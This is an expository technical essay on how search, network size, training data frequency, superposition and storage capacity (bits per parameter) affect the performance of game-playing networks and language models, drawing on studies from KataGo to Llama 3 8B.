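AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network has a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Without search, when it plays the move with the highest probability p, its rating is 3,055. Search adds more than 2,000 points without changing the network's parameters, so a program's rating is a poor measure of its network's capacity unless the amount of search is fixed.

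Jones measured how far search can replace training by testing partly trained Hex networks with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training compute, a network needed only about a fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating. Jones suggests that search takes little compute because it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. For any one network, though, the benefit of more search eventually levelled off.

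A smaller network can also search more positions in the same time. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four networks the same compute per move, the smallest could run up to 100 times as many simulations as the largest. Ratings still rose with size at first, but the trend broke down for larger networks, and it broke down at smaller sizes when there was less compute per move. The best network size for a program that has to move quickly is therefore smaller than it would be if only training compute mattered.

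### KataGo's growing networks

KataGo, an open-source Go program, enlarges its network during training. It starts with a small network, which generates games quickly while the play is still poor. Meanwhile, a larger network trains on the same games and takes over once its loss has caught up (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). In the 2019 run, the network grew from 6 blocks to 10 after 0.75 days, to 15 after 1.75 days and to 20 after 7.5 days. Wu estimates that all of KataGo's improvements together cut the computation needed by a factor of 50. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo overtook two earlier open programs after 513 GPU-days of training, and that its later networks were trained for more than 15,000.

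During a longer run in 2020, networks of three sizes trained side by side on almost the same games. The KataGo project published their ratings with equal amounts of search per move:

| Day of the run | 20 blocks | 30 wider blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1,346 | 1,412 | 1,406 |
| 78 | 1,455 | 1,551 | 1,554 |
| 117 | 1,529 | 1,643 | 1,687 |
| 145 | 1,539 | 1,648 | 1,690 |
| 157, after learning-rate cuts | 1,645 | 1,908 | 1,919 |

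The 40-block network's lead over the 20-block one grew from 60 points on day 47 to 158 on day 117, so size mattered more as training went on. But the 40-block network takes about twice as much compute per position, and according to KataGo's training site, doubling the speed of play is worth roughly 150 to 250 points. With equal thinking time, the smaller network would have been at least about as strong as the larger one on day 117.

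### Full capacity or stalled learning

The 40-block network gained 3 points from day 117 to day 145. It then gained 229 points in less than two weeks when the developers cut the learning rate in two steps, to a seventh of its previous value. The network had therefore not reached its capacity by day 145, even though its progress had nearly stopped. The developers had been experimenting with outside data since day 117, but they attribute the large gains to the learning rate. The higher rate had probably kept the parameters jumping around a good solution instead of settling into it.

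Smaller KataGo networks also improved with further training after larger ones had replaced them. The 10-block network had a rating of −280 when it stopped generating games and reached 300 after further training. The 15-block network went from 512 to 935, slightly above the 20-block network that had finished the 2019 run. According to KataGo's release notes, the later 20-block training used games from the bigger networks, so part of such gains may come from better examples. Even so, the smaller networks could represent much stronger play than they had reached in self-play.

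The same thing has happened with later KataGo networks. *KataGo's Extra Networks* lists a 6-block network from 2025 that may match or beat many of the project's older 10-block networks when given the same amount of search. In March 2026, the project adopted a 28-block network that an outside contributor had trained with a new optimizer, mostly on KataGo's existing public data. KataGo began switching to transformers that August, and in September its developers reported that training problems were probably limiting the transformers' performance too.

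The 6-block network also has a limit that more training can't remove. Information travels only a short distance across the board in each convolutional layer, so a network with so few layers can't take in the whole board at once. The project warns that the network may be unusually weak in fights between very large groups of stones. Because the limit comes from the number of layers, adding parameters without adding depth might not help.

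Self-play can also fail to produce the right examples, however many games it generates. Go programs all failed on a famous problem from an eighteenth-century collection. *Updates and a New Run*, published by Jane Street, describes training the strongest network from KataGo's 2019 run for a week on self-play focused on that problem. The resulting 20-block network found several important new moves, so its size hadn't prevented it from learning them, although the experiment doesn't show that it could have learned them without getting worse elsewhere. Another KataGo network became very strong on 9×9 boards through special training, but lost its ability to judge positions on other board sizes.

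A poor mix of training examples can make larger networks play worse than smaller ones. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks on checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the original networks had not reached perfect play. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions appear unusually often in training. The larger networks had a lower loss on these positions but a higher loss on early positions that mattered more for winning.

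Besides comparing a stalled network with a larger one, a developer could check for spare capacity by lowering the learning rate, trying another optimizer or training the network on games from a stronger player. In Connect Four, a developer could also train the stalled network on the solver's correct evaluations. If it then played better, the self-play process had caused the stall. If it didn't, the network's size or the optimizer could still be the cause. The small-game plateaus found by Jones and by Neumann and Gros are therefore limits on effective capacity, which may well be lower than what the networks could represent.

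### Why games may differ from language

In these games, every position has a definite result under perfect play, so nothing corresponds to L₀, the loss that even an ideal language predictor can't avoid. The best move can also be worked out from the rules alone, so search can make up for what a network hasn't learned. By contrast, a language model that hasn't learned the date of a treaty can't derive it with more computation. Self-play is more like reinforcement learning on language models, where the model also generates its own attempts and a program can often check them.

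In Neumann and Gros's experiments, the network made about 2,000 forward passes to generate games for every backward pass that adjusted its parameters. Almost all the training compute went into producing examples, so the 6ND rule doesn't apply. A stronger network also generates better examples for its later training, whereas a language model trained on a fixed collection of text gets the same examples whatever its size.

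The exponents aren't comparable with those in the Chinchilla formula either, because they describe playing strength rather than loss. Neumann and Gros found that the loss on positions labelled by a solver poorly predicted how strength grows with network size.

Board positions resemble words in that a few appear very often and most appear rarely. In the 2024 experiments, a position's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and networks learned the common positions best. In Connect Four, frequency mattered more than difficulty. The common positions come early in the game and take a solver the longest to work out, but the networks had a lower loss on them than on rarer, simpler ones.

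## Rare tasks given to OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters

The game-playing networks learned common positions best. Language models also learn common tasks best, and larger models can learn rarer ones. Huang and colleagues added invented tasks to the training text of five models from the open OLMo family and controlled how often each task appeared. All five models were trained on the same text, but the larger ones learned rare tasks that the smaller ones missed. The researchers' explanation is that tasks compete for a network's capacity, so a small network can fail to learn a task it could represent because training uses that capacity for more common ones.

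### Which features a network keeps

Huang and colleagues first worked this out in a toy model. In each task, the network calculates an answer from a list of input numbers. The answer depends on a few features, each of which is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a feature's strength is how much variation in the answer comes from it. The network compresses the inputs into w numbers, where w is its width, and a separate linear formula for each task turns those numbers into an answer. All tasks share the same w numbers, each of which can carry one feature.

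Training minimises the average error over the whole mixture. Leaving out a feature raises that average by the feature's utility,

u = π × λ

where π is the share of examples that come from the task and λ is the feature's strength. The best network of width w therefore keeps the w features with the highest utility. Suppose there are three tasks, and the most common one has two features:

| Feature | Frequency of its task | Strength | Utility |
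|---|---|---|---|
| First feature of task A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Second feature of task A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Only feature of task B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Only feature of task C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A network with two slots uses both for task A and learns nothing about B or C, for a loss of 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. If it used the second slot for B instead, the loss would be 0.45. The network needs a third slot to learn B and a fourth to learn C, even though a network with a single slot could learn C perfectly if it trained only on C.

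Two slots can't hold four features under any setting of the parameters, so this network lacks the representational capacity for the whole mixture. It has enough capacity for B or C alone, and the frequencies in the training data determine which tasks it doesn't learn.

When Huang and colleagues trained such networks on 32 tasks with one feature each, a network of width w learned almost exactly the w most common tasks. With several features per task, the loss on each task also matched the prediction. Frequency alone didn't always predict the order of learning, because a strong feature of a rare task can have a higher utility than a weak feature of a common one. Longer training didn't help. After a million steps, the loss on tasks that a network hadn't learned by step 100,000 was still close to the loss from guessing the average answer.

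### How common tasks erase rare ones

The utility rule describes the best solution but not how training reaches it. To study the training process, Huang and colleagues analyse a network with one slot and two equally strong tasks. The slot can point towards the common task (an angle θ of 0°), towards the rare task (90°) or anywhere in between. The loss is sin²θ on the common task and cos²θ on the rare one. A step on a common example reduces θ by about η × sin 2θ, where η is the learning rate, and a step on a rare example increases it by the same amount. Common examples arrive more often, so on average θ drifts towards zero.

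If a rare example has just moved the slot to a small angle θ₀, then after G steps on the common task the angle is about

θ_G ≈ θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

With a learning rate of 0.01, 82% of the change from a rare example remains after 10 common steps, 14% after 100 and almost none after 1,000. The network loses the little it learns from each rare example before it sees the next one.

Common tasks do less damage to rare features in a wider network. The updates from common tasks shrink as the error on those tasks falls, and a network with enough slots can reduce that error almost to zero. Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on these updates proportional to the square root of the remaining common-task signal, so cutting that signal to a hundredth cuts the limit to a tenth. A rare feature can then persist between examples of its task and grow with each new one.

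They tested this in the toy model by withholding the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then giving the network a batch with many examples of it, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. In narrow networks, the signal for the rare task rose after each of these batches and fell back to nearly zero before the next. Wide networks kept more of the signal between batches and increased it with later batches.

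### Two invented tasks in ordinary text

For the language models, Huang and colleagues used up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public collection of training text, in the same order for every model. The models' names understate their parameter counts:

| Model | Parameters | Width | Tokens per parameter after 210 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 64 | 30,000 |
| 20M | 28.8 million | 192 | 7,300 |
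| 300M | 371 million | 1,024 | 570 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 2,048 | 160 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 4,096 | 45 |

The smallest model has 8 layers and the others 16, so the models differ mainly in width.

The invented tasks used 100 random tokens, each assigned a value from 0 to 99 that the models never saw. Each example consists of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two further tokens, which show whether the first value is smaller than the second. For instance, "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze". In the modular-addition task, the answer is the token whose value is the sum of the two, wrapping round to 0 after 99. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and half were kept for testing, so a model that only memorised the training pairs would do badly on the test.

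The examples replaced the first few tokens of some training passages, at frequencies from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. In the comparison runs, a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ is one example per batch of about 4 million tokens. The lowest frequency is one example every ten batches, or about 5,000 examples in the whole run, so each training pair appears only about once.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. They also did better on the held-out pairs, so they had learned the rule. On modular addition, only the larger models grokked, and only when the task was fairly frequent.

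Larger models predict text better in general, which could by itself explain an advantage on rare tasks, so Huang and colleagues compared models at the point where they had the same loss on ordinary text. When the comparison task had a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ or more, models of every size had about the same loss on it, and the larger ones only needed less data to reach that loss. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, larger models had a lower loss on the task even when their loss on ordinary text was the same, and the smaller models levelled off one after another, each at a different loss. Larger models also did better at this frequency when all had used the same training compute.

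### Spaced examples and conflicting updates

The language models also forgot the comparison task between examples. Huang and colleagues kept the task's overall frequency fixed but changed its spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Short gaps had almost no effect on the model's loss on the task, but long gaps raised it. When the examples came every hundred batches, larger models retained more from one set of examples to the next.

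To look for the cause, they examined the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the comparison task. They calculated the direction in which the parameters would have to move to improve on all 10,000 pairs, and used cosine similarity to compare it with the direction of the actual updates. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular and so don't affect each other, at least for small steps.

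The part of each update that came from ordinary text had an average similarity to the task direction of about zero (± 0.02) in the 1B model and 0.10 (± 0.09) in the 20M model. When a batch contained task examples, the similarity of the whole update was 0.08 in the 1B model and 0.04 in the 300M model. In the 20M model, it varied so much between batches that the effect of the task examples was hard to detect.

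This fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than the results on loss. A positive average means that ordinary text pushed the 20M model slightly towards the task, so the case for interference depends on the wide swings. Some of the difference also comes from geometry. Each first-layer neuron in the 1B model has about ten times as many incoming parameters, and random directions are closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions. This is an advantage of width, but it doesn't show that neurons in the larger model are dedicated to the task.

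### Over-trained models

Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several complementary explanations of why larger models do better. They varied task complexity only in the toy model, because it is hard to define for a natural task, and they tested the language models on two artificial tasks. All five models started with the same learning rate. A rate that suits a 4-billion-parameter model may not suit one with 7 million, and a poor rate can flatten a learning curve, as KataGo's developers found. An unsuitable learning rate could explain some of the small models' plateaus.

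The experiments' most important gap on the question of compute is the lack of over-trained models of a useful size. The smallest models were trained on many tokens per parameter, but the 1B model had at most 160 and the 4B model 45, compared with 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. The toy model suggests that more training wouldn't enable a model to learn the rarest tasks, but nobody has shown this for a language model with billions of parameters.

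In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied heavy over-training in very small models. They trained a network with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, about 17,000 tokens per parameter. It couldn't reach a low loss in both languages at once, and the share of Spanish in the training text determined which language it was better at. This is the same competition as in the toy model, but between two very common tasks.

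They also took networks trained mainly on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on English text. A network trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but one trained on 17,000 got worse in English whenever it improved in Spanish. Larger networks forgot less than smaller ones that had started from the same loss. The greater forgetting after longer training offers one explanation for the harm that Springer and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models after very long pre-training.

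However, penalizing changes in the model's predictions reduced forgetting more than using a larger network did, and the penalty needs only text that the model generates itself. Most of these experiments used networks of at most 46 million parameters, and Marek and colleagues inferred how full a network was from its size and training instead of measuring it.

### Superposition and the size term

The toy model of Huang and colleagues gives each feature its own slot. Language models don't seem to do this, since they have at most several thousand dimensions to represent tens of thousands of tokens and many more concepts. They can fit more features than dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

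*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that share one dimension, where one could be stored as a positive number and the other as a negative one. A ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, can then recover either feature as long as both aren't active at once. If the features are rare enough, they are almost never active together, and the error nearly disappears. A purely linear formula, by contrast, always leaves at least half the variation of each feature unexplained. The toy networks above have only linear formulas, which is why width limits them so strictly.

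Superposition may explain why the size term in the loss formula shrinks as a power of the number of parameters. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress many features into w numbers and recover them with a ReLU. They used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped.

With strong weight decay, the networks kept roughly the most common features and dropped the rest, much as in the utility rule. The loss then depends on how common the dropped features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, the loss falls as 1/w^(a−1), where w is the network's width. For a = 1.2, making the network ten times as wide reduces the loss by only about 37%.

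When Liu and colleagues instead pushed every feature's vector towards a length of 1, the networks stored all the features with some overlap. The loss then came mostly from the squared overlaps between vectors. However well one arranges n vectors of length 1 in w dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

(n − w) / (w × (n − 1))

which is close to 1/w when n is much larger than w. For 50,000 vectors it is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves this part of the loss. The same 1/w law held for many different distributions of feature frequencies, though not for very uneven ones.

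Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the last layer, the average squared overlap between the vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/w. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/w^(0.91 ± 0.04). In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters N grows as about w^2.52, so an exact 1/w law would make the size term fall as 1/N^0.40. The refitted exponent is close but somewhat lower, at 0.35.

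The match is suggestive, but many mechanisms could produce an exponent near 1. The overlap measurements cover only the last layer, and the toy model does not represent depth. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss from limited depth shrinks about as fast as the loss from limited width, because developers usually increase both together. They expect depth to matter more in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

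If superposition is strong, a small network still stores rare features, but less accurately than common ones. In these experiments, this was because rare features overlapped more with other features than the most common ones did. That could be why the small OLMo models levelled off at different losses on the rare task, although nobody has tested the connection.

Training that encourages superposition might therefore raise a network's effective capacity without adding parameters, and Liu and colleagues suggest that less weight decay could help. But Kim and colleagues needed much more weight decay than usual when they trained repeatedly on the same text, so the suggestion probably applies only to training on fresh text.

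### Superposition during training

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how overlap between features affects the speed of learning. The researchers trained networks to reproduce a simple function of 1,024 features, some much more common than others. A network with a separate dimension for every feature learned them one after another, starting with the most common, and had learned only about 400 by the middle of training. When the frequencies had a long tail, its loss fell very slowly, in one case as about 1/t^0.09, where t is training time. At that rate, halving the loss would take roughly 2,000 times as much training.

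In a narrower network, a fixed random projection mixed the features together, so the network learned them all at once. Its loss fell roughly as 1/t regardless of how frequent each feature was, so doubling the training roughly halved the loss. It then levelled off at a value set by the network's width, and further training did not reduce it.

It's doubtful how far this applies to language models. The OLMo models learned tasks in order of frequency, which looks more like the behavior of the network without superposition. Language models' loss also falls much more slowly than 1/t. In the two Chinchilla fits, the data term falls as 1/D^0.28 or 1/D^0.37. Chen and colleagues used a random projection that stayed fixed during training, whereas a language model learns its own. They also don't have a full explanation for the 1/t law.

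### More examples in place of more parameters

A developer who wants a small network to learn a particular task can make the task more frequent in the training data instead of enlarging the network. In the three-task example, a network needs four slots to learn task C when C makes up 10% of the data. If C's share rises above 28%, with A and B reduced in proportion, C's utility exceeds that of A's second feature, and a network with two slots will learn C but get worse at A.

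Performance on the comparison task depended strongly on model size when each batch contained one example, but with ten examples per batch, models with the same general loss did about equally well. Ten examples with their end markers take up only about 40 of the 4 million tokens in a batch. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be more efficient than scaling up the model. This fits the finding that practice problems helped Llama 3 8B with mathematics but hardly helped the 405B model.

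Reweighting the training data works for a few chosen tasks, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Most of what a language model could learn is rare, and a developer can't make all of it common at once or even list it in advance. The data mixture may well be what limits performance on a single known skill, but across the many rare facts and skills, a larger network helps in a way that reweighting can't.

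## How many bits a network can store

If larger networks help most with rare facts, it matters how many facts a network of a given size can hold. Researchers have studied this storage capacity since the 1960s, usually by asking how much random data a network can memorize. Most estimates lie between 2 and 5 bits per parameter, although computers normally use 16 or 32 bits to store each parameter.

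### Two labels per parameter in a perceptron

A perceptron is a network with a single unit. It multiplies each of its k inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Notes on Classification Capacities*, Cover (1965) studied how much networks of such units can store. A single unit's capacity follows from a counting argument.

There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points with zeros and ones. The weights define a flat boundary through the origin (a line if k = 2, a plane if k = 3), and each point's label depends on which side of the boundary it falls on. T(n, k) is the number of labelings that some choice of weights can produce when the points have no accidental alignments.

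Now add one point to n − 1 others. Each labeling the perceptron could already produce gives the new point at least one label. Both labels are possible only if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point without changing the other labels, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight's worth of freedom, so this works for T(n − 1, k − 1) labelings. Therefore

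T(n, k) = T(n − 1, k) + T(n − 1, k − 1)

A perceptron with two weights can produce all 4 labelings of two points, 6 of the 8 labelings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labelings of four. In general, a perceptron with k weights can produce exactly half of all labelings of 2k points.

For large k, the share drops abruptly around that point. With 1,000 weights, an approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives about 99% for 1,900 points and 1.5% for 2,100. A large perceptron can therefore almost always store slightly fewer than two random labels per weight, but almost never many more. Each random label is one bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight. Elizabeth Gardner (1988) reached the same limit by using methods from statistical physics to calculate how the range of suitable weights shrinks to nothing as labels are added.

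A weight can have any number of digits, but most of them don't matter, because many slightly different weights produce the same labels.

The argument counts the labelings for which suitable weights exist, so it describes what a perceptron can represent. A simple training rule also finds such weights whenever they exist. Training networks with several layers comes with no such guarantee, so researchers usually measure their effective capacity by training them and measuring what they have stored.

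### Capacity and ease of training in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, which were common in language processing before transformers, read their input one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. Gated designs such as the LSTM have extra components that control how much of the old state to keep. They usually did better than basic recurrent networks, either because they could store more or because they were easier to train.

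To find out which, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained six designs to memorize random labels for random inputs. If a network gets a fraction p of b labels right, it has stored

b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits. With 1,000 labels, that is 1,000 bits if all are right, 531 if 90% are right and none if half are right, since guessing would do as well. An automatic search adjusted the number of labels and the training settings to make this figure as high as possible, using more than a thousand training runs for each network size.

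All the designs stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, averaging about 5. The basic design stored slightly more than the gated ones. When Collins and colleagues trained the networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia text, designs with the same number of parameters again performed almost equally.

The differences appeared on tasks that were hard to learn, such as adding numbers written as text. The basic network's best result on addition was still improving after 2,400 training runs with different settings. Among deeper networks, only the gated designs solved the hard tasks. Collins and colleagues concluded that most reported differences between designs came from how easy they were to train. They recommended the basic design to developers with a lot of compute for training and little for running the trained network, and a gated design in the opposite case.

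### Two bits per parameter for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with text that states facts. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, choosing each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. The number of possible combinations is

2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴

so it takes about 47.6 bits to specify one. For a million people, the names add about 7 bits each, for a total of about 55 million bits.

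The sentences also contain stock phrases, which a network soon learns to predict, so Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the loss on the words that carry the facts. If a person's details contain 47.6 bits of information and the network's remaining uncertainty about them is 10 bits, it has stored 37.6 bits.

The researchers trained transformers with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best networks stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. By their rule, a network needs about 30 million parameters to learn the million biographies almost perfectly. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Networks stored at least as much when the wording of the facts varied as when the same text was repeated.

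When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the Llama and Mistral designs stored about as much as GPT-2's, and so did a version of GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers. At 100 appearances, GPT-2's design stored up to 1.3 times as much as Llama's. As with recurrent networks, the designs differed more in how quickly they learned than in how much they could store.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a mixture-of-experts network with 32 sub-networks. It used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but an ordinary network with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much. Storage therefore depends mainly on the total number of parameters, even though compute depends on how many are used for each token.

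At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li think this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but that is a rough guess about how much knowledge 20.5 billion words contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024), that memorizing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 epochs.

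### Random strings and 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues got their figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter from transformers trained on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and each string carried 704 bits.

If a network assigns probability p to a string, the string can be encoded in −log₂ p bits. Before training, this length can't average less than 704 bits. If it falls to 104 bits after training, the network has memorized 600 bits of the string. Morris and colleagues added up the memorized bits over all the strings in a collection, then repeated the experiment with larger collections until the total stopped rising. They took the highest total as the network's capacity.

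One network with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. It trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings per step, so it would have seen each string in a set of that size about 57,000 times.

The method depends on the strings being random. If they were English, a network could predict them better just by learning spelling and grammar, and the improvement wouldn't show how much it remembered about any particular string. Random strings have no such patterns, so a network can encode one in well under 704 bits only by memorizing it. Tan, Du and Feng checked this in their own version of the experiment (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026). On 1,024 strings that were not in the training data, their networks saved less than a quarter of a bit per string.

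### Why more precision adds so little

Morris and colleagues stored each parameter as a 16-bit number in most of their experiments. When they switched to 32 bits, average capacity rose only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They concluded that most of the extra bits don't store data.

This may be because of how the two formats use their bits. Both use one bit for the sign and eight for the exponent, so they cover about the same range of values, and the 32-bit format's 16 extra bits all go to additional digits. The 16-bit format can already distinguish values less than 1% apart, and a smaller change to a parameter usually makes little difference to the network's predictions. The extra digits are therefore much like the later digits of a perceptron's weights.

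Allen-Zhu and Li's results also suggest that a parameter's last digits matter little. Rounding trained networks from 16 bits per parameter to 8 caused no noticeable loss of stored facts, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the variation comes from how long the networks trained. Tan and colleagues first trained a network with 2.2 million parameters on English text, then trained all its parameters on random strings. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By then, doubling the number of steps increased the amount stored by only 2 to 4%.

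They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters that developers train while the original network stays fixed. With about 37,000 parameters in each case, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and one on the attention layers stored 2.03, so storage per parameter depends on where the parameters are.

One of Tan and colleagues' adapters stored only 0.71 bits per parameter when attached to a fixed network with random parameters, because the scale of that network's output was too small for any token to get a probability above about 2%. After they added a single trainable number to rescale the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

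*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) gives the lowest estimate for a whole network, about 0.8 bits per parameter. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers to memorize one random label for each four-token input. Their networks, data and training all differed from those of Morris and colleagues, so it's hard to tell why their estimate is so much lower.

| Study | Network | What it memorized | Bits per parameter |
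|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Perceptron | Random labels | 2 |
| Collins and colleagues | Recurrent | Random labels | 3–6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Transformer | Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Transformer | Facts seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Transformer | Random strings | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Transformer | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Song and Ye | Transformer | Random labels | 0.8 |

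Song and Ye also measured how long memorizing takes. If f is the size of the data as a fraction of the network's capacity, their networks memorized it in about

12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

epochs. That is about 37 epochs for data that fill a tenth of the capacity, but about 3,100 for data that fill half. They didn't test fractions above 0.51, but at this rate filling a network completely would take an enormous amount of compute. A network can therefore have storage left that isn't worth the compute to fill.

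### Llama 3 8B's storage and its training text

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network the size of Llama 3 8B can store

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits

or 3.6 gigabytes. This assumes that the figure still holds for a network 400 times larger than the largest that Morris and colleagues used to measure it.

They put the 15 trillion tokens of training text at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. That seems too low for the raw text, since it is less than half a byte per token. A token of English is usually about four characters long, so 15 trillion tokens would take up roughly 60 terabytes.

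But 7 terabytes is close to the size of the text after very good compression. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.02 for a network of this size, which is 2.9 bits per token, or about 5.5 terabytes in total. This estimate is only approximate, because Llama 3 uses different tokens and data. The 5.5 terabytes are the information in the text that the network still can't predict, about 1,500 times what it could store. Its capacity is one bit for every 520 tokens of training text.

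### Whether the network is full

The calculation shows that Llama 3 8B can't have memorized more than a tiny part of its training text word for word. It doesn't show how much of its capacity the model has used, so we can't conclude that the model is full. It also doesn't show whether the model could use that capacity better.

One reason is that a network can learn a general rule, which can take far fewer bits to store than the examples it explains. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no network could store all their sums as separate facts. Yet in Papailiopoulos's contest, the smallest network with hand-set weights adds such pairs using 10 parameters.

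Song and Ye found something similar in trained networks. Their largest set of experiments used division modulo a prime. With the prime 113, the training set had 6,328 equations, and memorizing the answers would take about 43,000 bits. At the capacity they measured, a network would need about 55,000 parameters to store that much. Slightly smaller networks still got nearly all the answers right, including those to equations they hadn't seen. Somewhat larger networks had room to memorize the whole training set, but they also generalized straight away, because they learned the rule faster than they could have memorized the answers.

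Networks trained on ordinary text also shift from details to patterns. Morris and colleagues found that once the training text exceeded a network's capacity, the network retained less about individual passages and began to predict new text better. They observed double descent at the same point. With enough text, the network learned patterns that helped it complete new passages almost as often as passages from its training data. The researchers' method doesn't measure how many bits those patterns occupy, so we can't determine from it how much of Llama 3 8B's capacity is in use.

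The capacity estimates are also lower bounds. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce the loss, isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. A network that stores 3.6 bits per parameter after training might store more with a better training method. A single measurement can be misleading, as with the adapter that went from 0.71 to 3.23 bits.

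A more direct test is to teach a finished network something new and see what it loses. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with published language models whose parameters had been rounded to 4 bits. Each rounded value stands for a small range of original values, and the researchers adjusted the parameters only within those ranges, so that rounding them again would give back the published model. The adjusted models learned 83 to 99% of a set of real facts. The published models hadn't known those facts in the cases where the researchers checked. Within the range they tested, training rather than capacity limited how much a model learned.

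However, the adjusted parameters need more than 4 bits each, so the new facts were stored using extra bits that the published file lacked. Six rounds of adding facts also lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by nearly 14 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and by 3 to 5 points on three other tests. The share of new facts the model learned fell each round, from 76% in the first to 38% in the last.

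In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured the information in language models' internal states as the models processed text. Early in training, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model kept more and more information about its input. Later, it slowly dropped information that didn't help predict what came next. Smaller models had trouble with this second stage. The measurements cover internal states rather than parameters, so they don't show how many bits a network stores, but they suggest that small models are worse at discarding detail selectively.

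Llama 3 8B probably has to give up some knowledge to gain more. Marek and colleagues found that heavily over-trained small networks got worse at English when they learned Spanish, and Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a network's weights does more damage after longer training. But a network that has to give up knowledge can still improve by replacing little-used details with something more useful.

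### What a capacity figure can tell a designer

In *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks*, Friedland and Krell (2018) propose using capacity to choose a network's size. They treat a trained network as a message to someone who has the inputs but not the labels, and ask how many labels that person could recover from its parameters. Extending the perceptron argument to larger networks, they conclude that, at best, a network can store any set of random labels up to one label per parameter. At two labels per parameter, it can store only half of all possible sets. Real data contain patterns, so they should need fewer parameters than random labels do. In theory, then, it wastes resources to give a network more parameters than random labels would require.

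A network can be large enough by this rule and still be less accurate than a larger one. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so the labels contain about 12.8 million bits, and a network with 12.8 million parameters should be large enough. ResNet-50 has twice that many, but ResNet-101, with 44.5 million, was still more accurate in Wightman and colleagues' experiments. The rule estimates how large a network must be to memorize the training labels, not how large it must be to classify new photographs well.

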